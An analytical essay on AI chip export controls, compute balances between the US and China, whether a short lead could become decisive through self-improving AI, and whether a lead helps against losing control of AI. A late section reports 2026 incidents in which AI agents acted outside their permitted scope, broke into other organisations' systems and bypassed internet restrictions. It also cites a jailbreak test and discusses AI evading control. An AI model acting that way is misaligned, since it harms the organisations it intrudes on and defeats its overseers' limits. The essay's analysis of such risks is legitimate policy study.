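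Chips also get past export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. The controls failed on a larger scale when TSMC made about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside chips) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Heim estimates that these were equivalent to about a million H100s.

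A single stolen model can wipe out most of a lead in models, because the thief can run it on every suitable chip they own. Smuggling reduces a lead in chips only in proportion to the number smuggled, and somebody has to buy each chip and move it across a border. A stock of chips does need constant renewal, though, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

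### From chips to agents

To see what a lead in chips buys, suppose State A has a million H200s and State B has 200,000, and both have the same model. Each state uses half its chips to run the model and half for research and training, which is roughly how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. As before, a server with eight chips produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 125 per chip. An agent that works without a break uses, say, 50 tokens a second. Then

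agents = chips × share running models × tokens per chip ÷ tokens per agent.

State A can run 1.25 million agents at once and State B can run 250,000. The ratio is 5 to 1, the same as the ratio of chips, whatever speeds one assumes. How much work the agents do depends on how long the model thinks about each task.

| Tokens per task | State A, tasks a day | State B, tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 54 million | 10.8 million |
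| 10 million | 540,000 | 108,000 |

Suppose each state intercepts 300,000 foreign conversations a day that are worth analysing. At 100,000 tokens per conversation, both states can analyse all of them using little of their capacity, so State A's fivefold advantage gains it nothing on this job. At 10 million tokens per conversation, State A can still analyse everything, but State B has to leave out nearly two-thirds. More chips help only once there is more useful work than the state with fewer chips can do, and the longer thinking that Ord describes means it takes fewer tasks to reach that point.

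### When a better model beats more copies

Suppose instead that State B, with fewer chips, has a much better model. Both states want to break into the same kind of network. B can run 10 attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, so its chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. A can run 50 attempts.

| Chance that one attempt by A succeeds | Chance that at least one of 50 succeeds |
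|---|---|
| 5% | 92% |
| 2% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0% | 0% |

If A can make five times as many attempts as B, it does about as well as B when its model succeeds a fifth as often. If A's model is much worse than that, B wins, and if it can't do some necessary step at all, no number of copies will help. The UK AI Security Institute saw something like this when GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of a simulated 32-step attack. A thousand copies might well have all failed at that step.

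The calculation also overstates the value of quantity because it treats the attempts as independent, when copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The state also has to be able to tell which attempts succeeded. A hacker knows at once whether he is inside the network, but a general with fifty war plans can't tell which is best until the war. Quantity makes up for quality best in work that is easy to check, such as finding software flaws, and worst in judgements such as whether a missile launcher in a photograph is a decoy.

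A state can also use spare chips to let a model think longer on each task instead of making more attempts. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times the compute per task improves a model about as much as using 3 to 10 times the training compute, though the gains often level off after a few more tenfold increases. At the growth rates above, a developer six and a half months behind has in effect trained with about a quarter of the leader's compute. It would need roughly 4 to 22 times as much compute per task to make up for that. China could supply this much compute for its army's most important problems, but hardly for everything.

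### How many chips each side has

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* (Barath Harithas, 2025) projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. It counted an H20 the same as a much faster chip and left out smuggled and rented chips. Newer estimates convert all chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

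In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up all the ways China gets compute. It estimated about 460,000 H100-equivalents from legal purchases abroad, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. Chips that Chinese companies rented abroad added about a million, the most uncertain of the four figures. The total was 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague estimated how much compute China's AI developers and users needed and also got about 2.8 million, though he says his method involved more guesswork.

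The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of them. That is about 14 million, or five times China's total. Chinese companies probably rent some of those chips, which would make the true ratio a little smaller.

| Estimate | What it counts | China | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, for the end of 2025 | Number of chips | 4.6 million chips | 3 to 1 |
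| ChinaTalk, April 2026, with Epoch AI's figure for five US companies | H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips | 2.8 million | 5 to 1 |
| RAND, April 2025 | Share of total compute | 12% | 6 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where new compute has gone since 2022, from customs and production data | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026, in ServerNews | H100-equivalents from all sources; the ratio is for training compute only | 4.6 million | 16 to 1 |

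The Institute for Progress estimates a much higher total for China than ChinaTalk did six months earlier. New chips must account for some of the increase, but the ranges are too wide to tell how much. Counts of individual data centres are less helpful because China discloses so little. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat such figures for China as lower bounds.

H100-equivalents compare chips by arithmetic speed, which is a questionable measure for armies that mainly want to run models. By that measure, China's 1.5 million H20s count as only about 224,000 H100s. If each H20 were worth a whole H100 for running models, China's total in April would have been about 4.1 million instead of 2.8 million. But the Americans' newest chips are also better at running models than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its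 arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The ratio for running models could therefore be smaller or larger than the table suggests.

China's own factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Imports could add to China's compute much faster. Three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. US decisions about H200 sales could therefore affect the size of China's stock over the next few years more than Huawei's production does.

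### An army may need very few chips

An army would use only part of its country's chips in a war. If the Chinese army got 1% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's figure and used them only to run models, it could run about 70,000 agents around the clock under the assumptions above. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre, but it might be enough for nearly everything an army now knows how to do with AI, and a government at war could take the data centre over in a day.

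Harithas makes a similar argument about training. He compares compute to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require a country to have as many warheads as its rival. In his view, China needs only enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans, and in 2025 he thought it could already gather that many. But he expects this approach to stop working if training a single frontier model takes millions of chips by 2030.

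Public records of Chinese military purchases also show small numbers of chips. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported finding 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. In January 2024, Reuters found tender documents showing that Chinese military bodies, research institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips since the controls began. Armies don't publish their most sensitive purchases, and they can use the data centres of friendly companies, so the records are a poor guide to the total. But the purchases suggest that export controls can't keep a few hundred chips from the Chinese army, for the same reasons they can't keep eight from a criminal gang.

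The best reply is that an army draws on the whole economy. The companies that design its missiles, test its software and repair its networks need compute too, and they can't use the chips the army takes. Military demand may also grow well beyond 1% if agents take over much of the work of headquarters and cyber defence. A war over Taiwan could cut off TSMC's chips, leaving both sides to rely largely on those they already had. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

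This reply assumes that China is short of chips and uses the ones it has, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service in early 2025, presumably because it couldn't meet demand. But AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) also cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle, partly because state-owned companies ran their data centres badly. An army could take over idle chips without depriving other users, provided it could find engineers to make them work. If most of those chips are still idle, the Chinese army is for now limited more by a shortage of people who can use them than by the American lead in chips.

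Total compute matters least for the small models that run on weapons. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese officials and companies care more about efficiency, adoption and putting AI into the physical world than about reaching human-level AI first, partly because they lack compute. An army with the same priorities would put its effort into drones and other machines that carry their own chips. Those chips are cheap, and China has plenty of factories that can build them into machines. Someone still has to train the recognition model and update it as the enemy changes its camouflage, but a modest cluster can do this for a model small enough to fit on a drone.

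## When would a lead of a few months be decisive?

An army with its own drones and an AI model a few months behind the best has little to fear from a rival with the best model, unless those months contain years of progress. That could happen if AI started doing most of the research that improves AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made the best-known case for this in 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that, in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In those months the leader would go from roughly human-level AI to AI far better than people. He thought the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear weapons.

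Writers on AI strategy call a lead that lets its holder overpower or lock out all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. It is the best reason to want the largest possible lead in compute instead of a set gap. But the argument needs all of these assumptions:

1. AI progress speeds up sharply (a "takeoff").
2. Compute determines how fast each side moves.
3. The rival can't copy what the leader has.
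4. The leader can turn its advantage into lasting power.

If each assumption has a 70% chance of being true given the ones above it, the whole argument has a 24% chance. That chance could still justify an expensive policy if the loser would never recover.

### How months become years

At a steady pace, a six-month lead equals six months of progress. But if the leader's AI makes research ten times faster, the leader makes five years of progress at the old pace in the six months before the rival gets the same speedup. The rival is still six months behind after that, but the gap between their models is now what used to take five years to cover.

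| Speed of research | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| 2 times faster | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 times faster | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 25 times faster | 6 years | 12.5 years | 25 years |

The bottom row uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group estimates that if AI systems increased the research workforce a thousandfold, and each one was as productive as the best human researchers, progress would be only 25 times faster, because the researchers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

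A real speed-up would come gradually and might fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding people and chips. It uses *A* for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a 1% rise in *A* makes researchers find further improvements E% faster. The growth rate of *A* then falls over time if E is below 1, stays the same if E is 1, and keeps rising if E is above 1.

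E also determines how a lead changes over time. A developer with a six-month lead is ahead by the amount *A* grows in six months. When E is below 1, that gap gets proportionally smaller each year, even if the rival stays six months behind. A constant six-month lead keeps growing in value without extra chips or staff only when E is above 1.

E is the sum of two effects. The first is that past discoveries change how hard the next one is to find, usually making it harder. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect alone leaves E well below 1. The second effect is specific to AI. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which then helps find better algorithms.

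### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this second effect would have to be. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the extra research productivity from one more point of AI capability, and the points of capability gained from better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Points are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithms that are 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 points, so each point must make research at least 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

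The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, whereas studies in early 2025 had not clearly shown any gain. The Claude models of those two periods are 16 points apart, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point.

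The 15% threshold could be too high or too low. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI thinks possible, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a fourfold gain would be enough. But growth in research effort has probably sped up as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return to research and pushes the threshold back up. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the feedback was still too weak in 2026, but weak evidence about 2028.

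Anthropic published more direct evidence in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It reports that AI systems could reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data about 20% of the time in 2024, and that fifteen months later they had nearly reached the maximum score on the test. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic comparison, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for 2025 models.

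Yet faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest part limits the overall speed. If AI did a share *p* of the work instantly, the whole process would go at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. For research to go ten times faster, AI would need to take over at least 90% of the work, where the work includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

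No developer seems to be close to that. In its July 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic puts the model below the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and describes it as "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". Anthropic is judging its own product, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence. The company gave METR unpublished material, including some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report from February.

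Forecasts vary a lot. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the study's, since a system could build its successor without doing so much faster than people do.

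### Has progress levelled off?

A government that expects a plateau has much less reason to want the largest possible lead. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* made this argument in February 2026 about the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It reasoned that if superintelligence were close and needed the best chips, delaying China by a few years would let American firms get there first and gain a permanent advantage. But scaling seemed "to have hit a wall", and leading models had become hard to tell apart. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had built a model with similar coding abilities using only Chinese chips. Strict controls would therefore mostly deprive American companies of their largest foreign market.

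The claim of a plateau was out of date within two months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and METR found that it could complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR can measure. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from its index scores that Anthropic made at least half a year of normal progress in two months. The model also had effects outside the tests. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) says that the makers of the Firefox browser, who had access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

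Progress continued after the spring. By Anthropic's own figures, reported in R&D World, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in September on a test of scientific research tasks, against 24.7% for Fable 5. The gain far exceeds the standard error of about 4 points, though the newer model also uses more computing to reach its score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that tests researchers designed to last for years now become too easy for models within months.

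Brookings was closer to the truth when it said models had become hard to tell apart. On a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers, the best models of four companies were within 25 rating points of each other in March 2026. Under the usual rating formula, voters would prefer the top one to the fourth only about 54% of the time. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, so voters would still choose DeepSeek's answer nearly 40% of the time. But everyday questions are a poor test of the abilities that worry governments, such as breaking into networks.

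A jump like Mythos Preview's doesn't show that a takeoff has begun, either. According to the technical explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic looks for acceleration by splitting the trend in its models' scores at an earlier model and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up, but one unusually good model can raise the ratio temporarily. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, returned to the older trend line. According to Segal, many leaders of frontier labs think superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if the scaling laws continue to hold, but 2026 has shown only that progress hasn't stopped.

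### Does compute set the pace?

The AI Futures Project thinks compute matters far more than talent. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests the company considers compute more valuable. The group also argues that if a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only 25 times, even having four times as many researchers would barely help China.

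This last step is doubtful. If speed follows a power law in which a thousandfold increase makes progress 25 times as fast, a fourfold increase makes it nearly twice as fast. That is a sizable effect in a race that months might decide, though the talent pool available to American companies is surely more than a quarter the size of China's.

Anthropic thinks extra chips let developers both train bigger models and run more experiments to find better algorithms, so a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues suggests a related reason chip controls could work, because some algorithms help only at large scale. In their extreme example, capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithm quality and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. A rival short of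 chips would then gain little by stealing the leader's methods.

The main evidence on the other side is the small gap between American and Chinese models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the American advantages in compute and private AI investment ($109 billion in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China) haven't produced a lasting lead in capability. This is a good objection to the hope that a tenfold advantage in compute brings a lead of years, but a weaker one to the claim that compute sets the pace. In the simple model used earlier, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of only about ten months, even without any copying.

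National totals can also be misleading, since a country's compute is divided among many companies. The AI Futures Project expected China to concentrate two-thirds of its compute in one project, which would then have 10% of the world's total, while the leading American company would have 15% to 20%. A five-to-one advantage between the countries would then shrink to less than two to one between the leading projects. By the same simple model, that would amount to a lead of two or three months. So far China hasn't concentrated its compute this way, and Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek still train their own models.

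It is also unclear whether a chip shortage would prevent a rival's takeoff or only delay it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how strongly AI feeds back into research with how quickly research gets harder. If the ratio, R, is above 1, each gain leads to a bigger one in the next generation of models. In the paper's basic model, more compute speeds everything up but doesn't change R, so chip controls would delay a takeoff in China but not prevent it.

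In Burtsev's model, the length of the development cycle also limits how much a short lead can achieve. A cycle is the time it takes to build an improvement into a working successor, and a gain can multiply by at most R per cycle, however many chips a developer has. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, a six-month lead allows only one doubling. For such a lead to bring anything like five years of progress, AI would also have to shorten the cycle drastically.

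The date of a takeoff matters too. The AI Futures Project expected the crucial period to be 2027 to 2028, when China would still depend partly on smuggled chips. If it comes in the 2030s, the group thinks China will be in a strong position, because by then it could make large numbers of its own chips. The group estimates that strict enforcement, particularly on chipmaking equipment, could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s. For someone who expects a takeoff around 2032, controls on equipment therefore matter more than this year's chip sales.

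### Can a rival copy the lead?

A takeoff would make theft much more valuable. If the leader's research is going ten times faster and a spy copies the weights after four months, the rival gains more than three years of normal progress at once. It would have fewer chips to run the stolen model on, but it could immediately use the model to start developing the next one.

Better security takes time to build. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rates the security of AI companies at around level 2 or 3 on a scale where 5 is the highest, and says no quick fix would get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A company that waits for the takeoff before improving its security would therefore have only its old defences to protect its most valuable model.

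Methods also leak, and the AI Futures Project thinks this is why the big AI companies of both countries stay within about a year of each other. A government could isolate the researchers on a military base without phones, but the group expects many would quit.

Secrecy may have another drawback. In Burtsev's model, improvements that pass between laboratories can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is. If a takeoff happens this way, a leader that cuts itself off to protect its advantage might end the acceleration that made the advantage valuable. The model uses no real data, however.

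Anthropic is more optimistic. It says that stopping chip smuggling, closing access to foreign data centres and preventing distillation could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, about two to four times the present gap. The company would profit from all these measures, and it doesn't show how it arrived at that figure. The Institute for Progress estimated a lead of only about 13 months without distillation, so a 24-month lead would also require a much larger advantage in compute.

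Foreign policy experts are split on whether the ability to build frontier AI models will spread. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed 362 people in the spring of 2026 about 2035. Of these, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier models, and 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Only 10% chose a point near the middle of the scale. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or more. Most respondents didn't consider themselves very familiar with the technical side of AI, so the survey is better evidence that experts disagree than of what will happen.

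### Can the leader make its advantage last?

Supporters of racing expect a leader that gets five years ahead to automate whole industries and produce so much that nobody can compete. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the idea that at some point a leader could maintain its advantage indefinitely or even increase it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a state with such an advantage could change international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", meaning from a world where no authority stands above states to one where a single state does.

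*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that a takeoff would give a country this much power so quickly. One view it considers is that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Even brilliant designs have to be built in factories, which need machines, materials and workers. If the leader needs three years to build what its AI has designed, a rival six months behind has plenty of time to respond.

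Cunningham and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They think a takeoff is more likely in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, than in all tasks at once. The leader might then be years ahead at finding flaws in software but barely ahead at building submarines. Hacking is the best candidate for a quick decisive advantage, because it needs no factory. Anthropic expects that a government could put a new model's targeting or hacking skills to use within weeks. Still, an attacker trying to disable a nuclear arsenal would have to break into isolated systems without being able to test the attack on them first, and if it missed a few missiles, the rival could retaliate.

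Anthropic wants a large lead but doesn't claim that it would be decisive. It says the word "race" falsely implies a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest over how the world uses AI. This claim is more modest than Aschenbrenner's and supports a more modest policy. If the contest never ends, each extra month of lead has some value, but no particular month justifies doing whatever it takes to gain it.

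### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan announced the policy of seeking the largest possible lead in AI chips in 2022. He has since co-written a framework in which that policy is right only in some circumstances. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for "bounded and jagged" abilities that are impressive but uneven and eventually level off. They also ask whether catching up is hard or easy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using existing AI. Combining the answers gives eight possible worlds.

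| World | Where AI is heading | Catching up | China | Advice on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten to the limits of enforceability, at every layer of the chip supply chain |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | None specific; protect weights, compute and talent |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
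| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | None specific |
| 5 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | Still valuable, but avoid hindering American sales abroad |
| 6 | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | None specific; keep critical parts of the technology at home |
| 7 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful |
| 8 | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | None specific |

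The framework recommends the tightest controls only in World 1, where superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing. Controls are still worth having in World 5, where superintelligence isn't possible. Brookings cites the framework to argue for looser controls, but the absence of superintelligence doesn't justify them unless it is also easy for China to catch up. Brookings does point to China's progress, which is the stronger part of its argument.

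The current situation doesn't fit neatly into any row. Chinese developers reproduce much of what a new American model can do within about half a year, but China is a long way from making enough chips. Sullivan and Feldman recognise that software may be much easier to copy than hardware, but their framework gives one answer for both. China is also racing only in part, since its companies train models close to the frontier while its government stresses adoption.

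The two authors say that tightening export controls can make catching up harder and loosening them can make it easier, so the controls partly determine which world the United States is in. Justifying strict controls by saying that catching up is hard is therefore circular if it is hard only because of the controls.

For uncertain cases they suggest deciding which world is most likely, testing each policy against it, and then hedging against the worst worlds, with attention to which policies the government could reverse. Chip sales are hard to reverse because nobody can recall the chips. Refusing to sell looks easier to reverse, but the orders may have gone to Huawei by then. Selling older chips in limited numbers is a reasonable compromise between these risks for someone who thinks World 1 is unlikely, but someone who thinks it likely should oppose the sale, as Sullivan does.

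### What a rival does when it expects to lose

The analysis so far treats China's behaviour as fixed, apart from whether it races. But if a short lead is so valuable, China also has a strong reason to prevent it. A government that expected to be permanently powerless within a year would accept risks it would otherwise reject.

Theft is the easiest response and the least likely to start a war. Chip controls increase the incentive to steal, because a state that can't train a model itself has more to gain from stealing one. Hendrycks and colleagues predict the more drastic responses of sabotage and military strikes, and *Against racing to AGI* also expects states to consider both to avoid subservience to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the situation a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to make itself safer threatens the other. It adds that at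 most one side can win such a race and that the winner might not be the United States.

China would have reason to be afraid. Sullivan and Feldman say that if the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching it. They also expect that even if China hadn't been racing before, it would probably start immediately. Under World 1, they consider an agreement between the two countries to limit development, but think it would be fragile because each side would gain by breaking it and could hardly check whether the other was complying.

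Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion about large leads. It thinks an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression and improve the prospects for cooperation on safety, while a close race would push both sides to cut corners. Which view is right depends largely on what the Chinese government believes about AI. If it sees AI as something like electricity, it would find being two years behind unpleasant but bearable and might well negotiate, but it would treat the same gap as an emergency if it agreed with Aschenbrenner that such a lead is decisive. American officials who call the race decisive to win support for chip controls may be spreading that belief in Beijing.

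In Burtsev's model, a developer can cross the threshold for self-amplifying progress before anyone sees progress speed up, so even the leader might not know at first. A rival watching from outside would know less. If a takeoff lasts only a few months, a rival that waits for proof will be too late to act, so a government that believed one was under way would have to decide on suspicion. The most exposed target might be the factories in Taiwan that make most of the leader's newest chips, rather than a laboratory.

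## Does a compute lead lower the risk of losing control of AI?

A compute lead probably makes it easier for a leading AI developer to be careful, but doesn't ensure that it will be. Many people who worry mainly about losing control of AI still support chip controls on China. They think the risk comes from the most advanced systems at any given time, rather than from a fixed level of capability, and that the best protection is a responsible leader with time to spare. Others think nobody could control systems above a certain level of capability. If so, a lead only affects who loses control first.

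### The case for a margin

Pilz and colleagues think dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, would probably appear first at the few developers with the most compute. If one of these developers builds a system that behaves strangely, the developer needs time to study the problem, and with a large enough lead it can take that time without a rival overtaking it.

The more the leader slows down, the sooner its lead runs out. If it drops to a fraction *s* of its usual pace while the rival continues at full speed, a lead of *L* months lasts L ÷ (1 − s) months.

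| Leader's pace | 6-month lead | 13-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6 months | 13 months | 2 years |
| Half speed | 1 year | 2.2 years | 4 years |
| Three-quarter speed | 2 years | 4.3 years | 8 years |

The columns show roughly the present American lead, the Institute for Progress's estimate of the lead without distillation, and the largest lead Anthropic hopes for. The leader might have somewhat more time than the table suggests, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones and would probably slow down if American companies did.

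A lead in compute is also easier to recover than a lead in models. If a leader with ten times as many chips as its rival stopped training for six months and the rival caught up, the leader's next full-size training run would put it about ten months ahead again, by the simple model used earlier. This would help little if a takeoff began during the pause.

Anthropic expects companies to cut corners in a close race and thinks governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also doubts that Chinese laboratories would be careful leaders. It says only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and it cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, against 8% for American models. But the DeepSeek test measures misuse, and a model that refuses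 to help a criminal could still escape its developer's control. The test results don't show that American laboratories are better at preventing that.

Sullivan and Feldman reach a similar conclusion for one of their eight worlds, in which superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China isn't racing. They think the United States could then comfortably slow its own developers until safety work catches up. If catching up is easy, they think slowing down is riskier, because China might race in secret. The margin argument therefore works best when rivals can't catch up quickly, which chip controls are meant to ensure.

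### Why a lead may not buy caution

Export controls on China don't limit what an American developer builds. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside their permitted scope, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. Stricter limits on Chinese buyers would not have prevented these incidents.

Chip controls protect one country's lead over another, but companies decide whether to pause development. An American company that stops for six months has to worry about American competitors, which can buy all the chips they can afford. In March 2026, the best models from the top four companies were nearly tied in public voting. Having China a year behind gives a company in that position almost no extra time to pause.

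Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy applies the margin argument, and it supports Anthropic's claim that close races weaken safety commitments. But the competitor needn't be Chinese, so tighter chip controls might never create the lead that Anthropic would need to pause.

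Governments can also treat a lead as a reason to keep going. In September President Trump said the American lead over China was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". If the margin argument described how leaders behave, a president who believed his country was that far ahead should have been unusually willing to slow down.

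Stopping training creates its own risk if chips keep accumulating. Training compute is growing fivefold a year and algorithms are improving threefold, so a developer that stopped for a year and then used everything it had would increase its effective compute 15-fold in one step, without anyone having tested the models in between.

Chip controls might also make China race harder or refuse to cooperate. After the United States restricted rented chips on 16 November, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, but Xi Jinping still met Trump three days later. On 24 November China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A researcher at the ministry said China still had many options,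 depending on how the rules affected its companies. So controls of this size don't seem to end cooperation, at least not immediately. The episode doesn't show whether Chinese laboratories will now take more risks with their models.

### The pauses of 2026

American developers paused some training and testing in 2026, but briefly and in response to incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

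In September, after a new incident, OpenAI stopped again, saying it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that it also shelved the planned October release of a new model because of safety test results.

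A two-week pause uses about a thirteenth of a six-month lead, so pauses like these hardly needed a large lead over China. It is less clear whether the pauses worked. OpenAI had to stop again within a month of restarting, which suggests two weeks was too short but doesn't show whether a year would have been enough.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, then industry coordination on the pace of progress, and finally global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The second step would fill the gap left by chip controls, because it deals with the competitors a pausing company actually fears. But it needs nearly everyone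 to take part, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

The US government has so far asked AI companies for monitoring, not a slower pace. On 3 December it met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Unlike export controls, these measures apply to the leading companies, but the companies can still build whatever they like.

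### A ceiling for everyone

If nobody can control AI systems above some level of capability, a longer lead helps only if the leader learns how to control them before the lead runs out. Researchers at MIRI think that could take decades.

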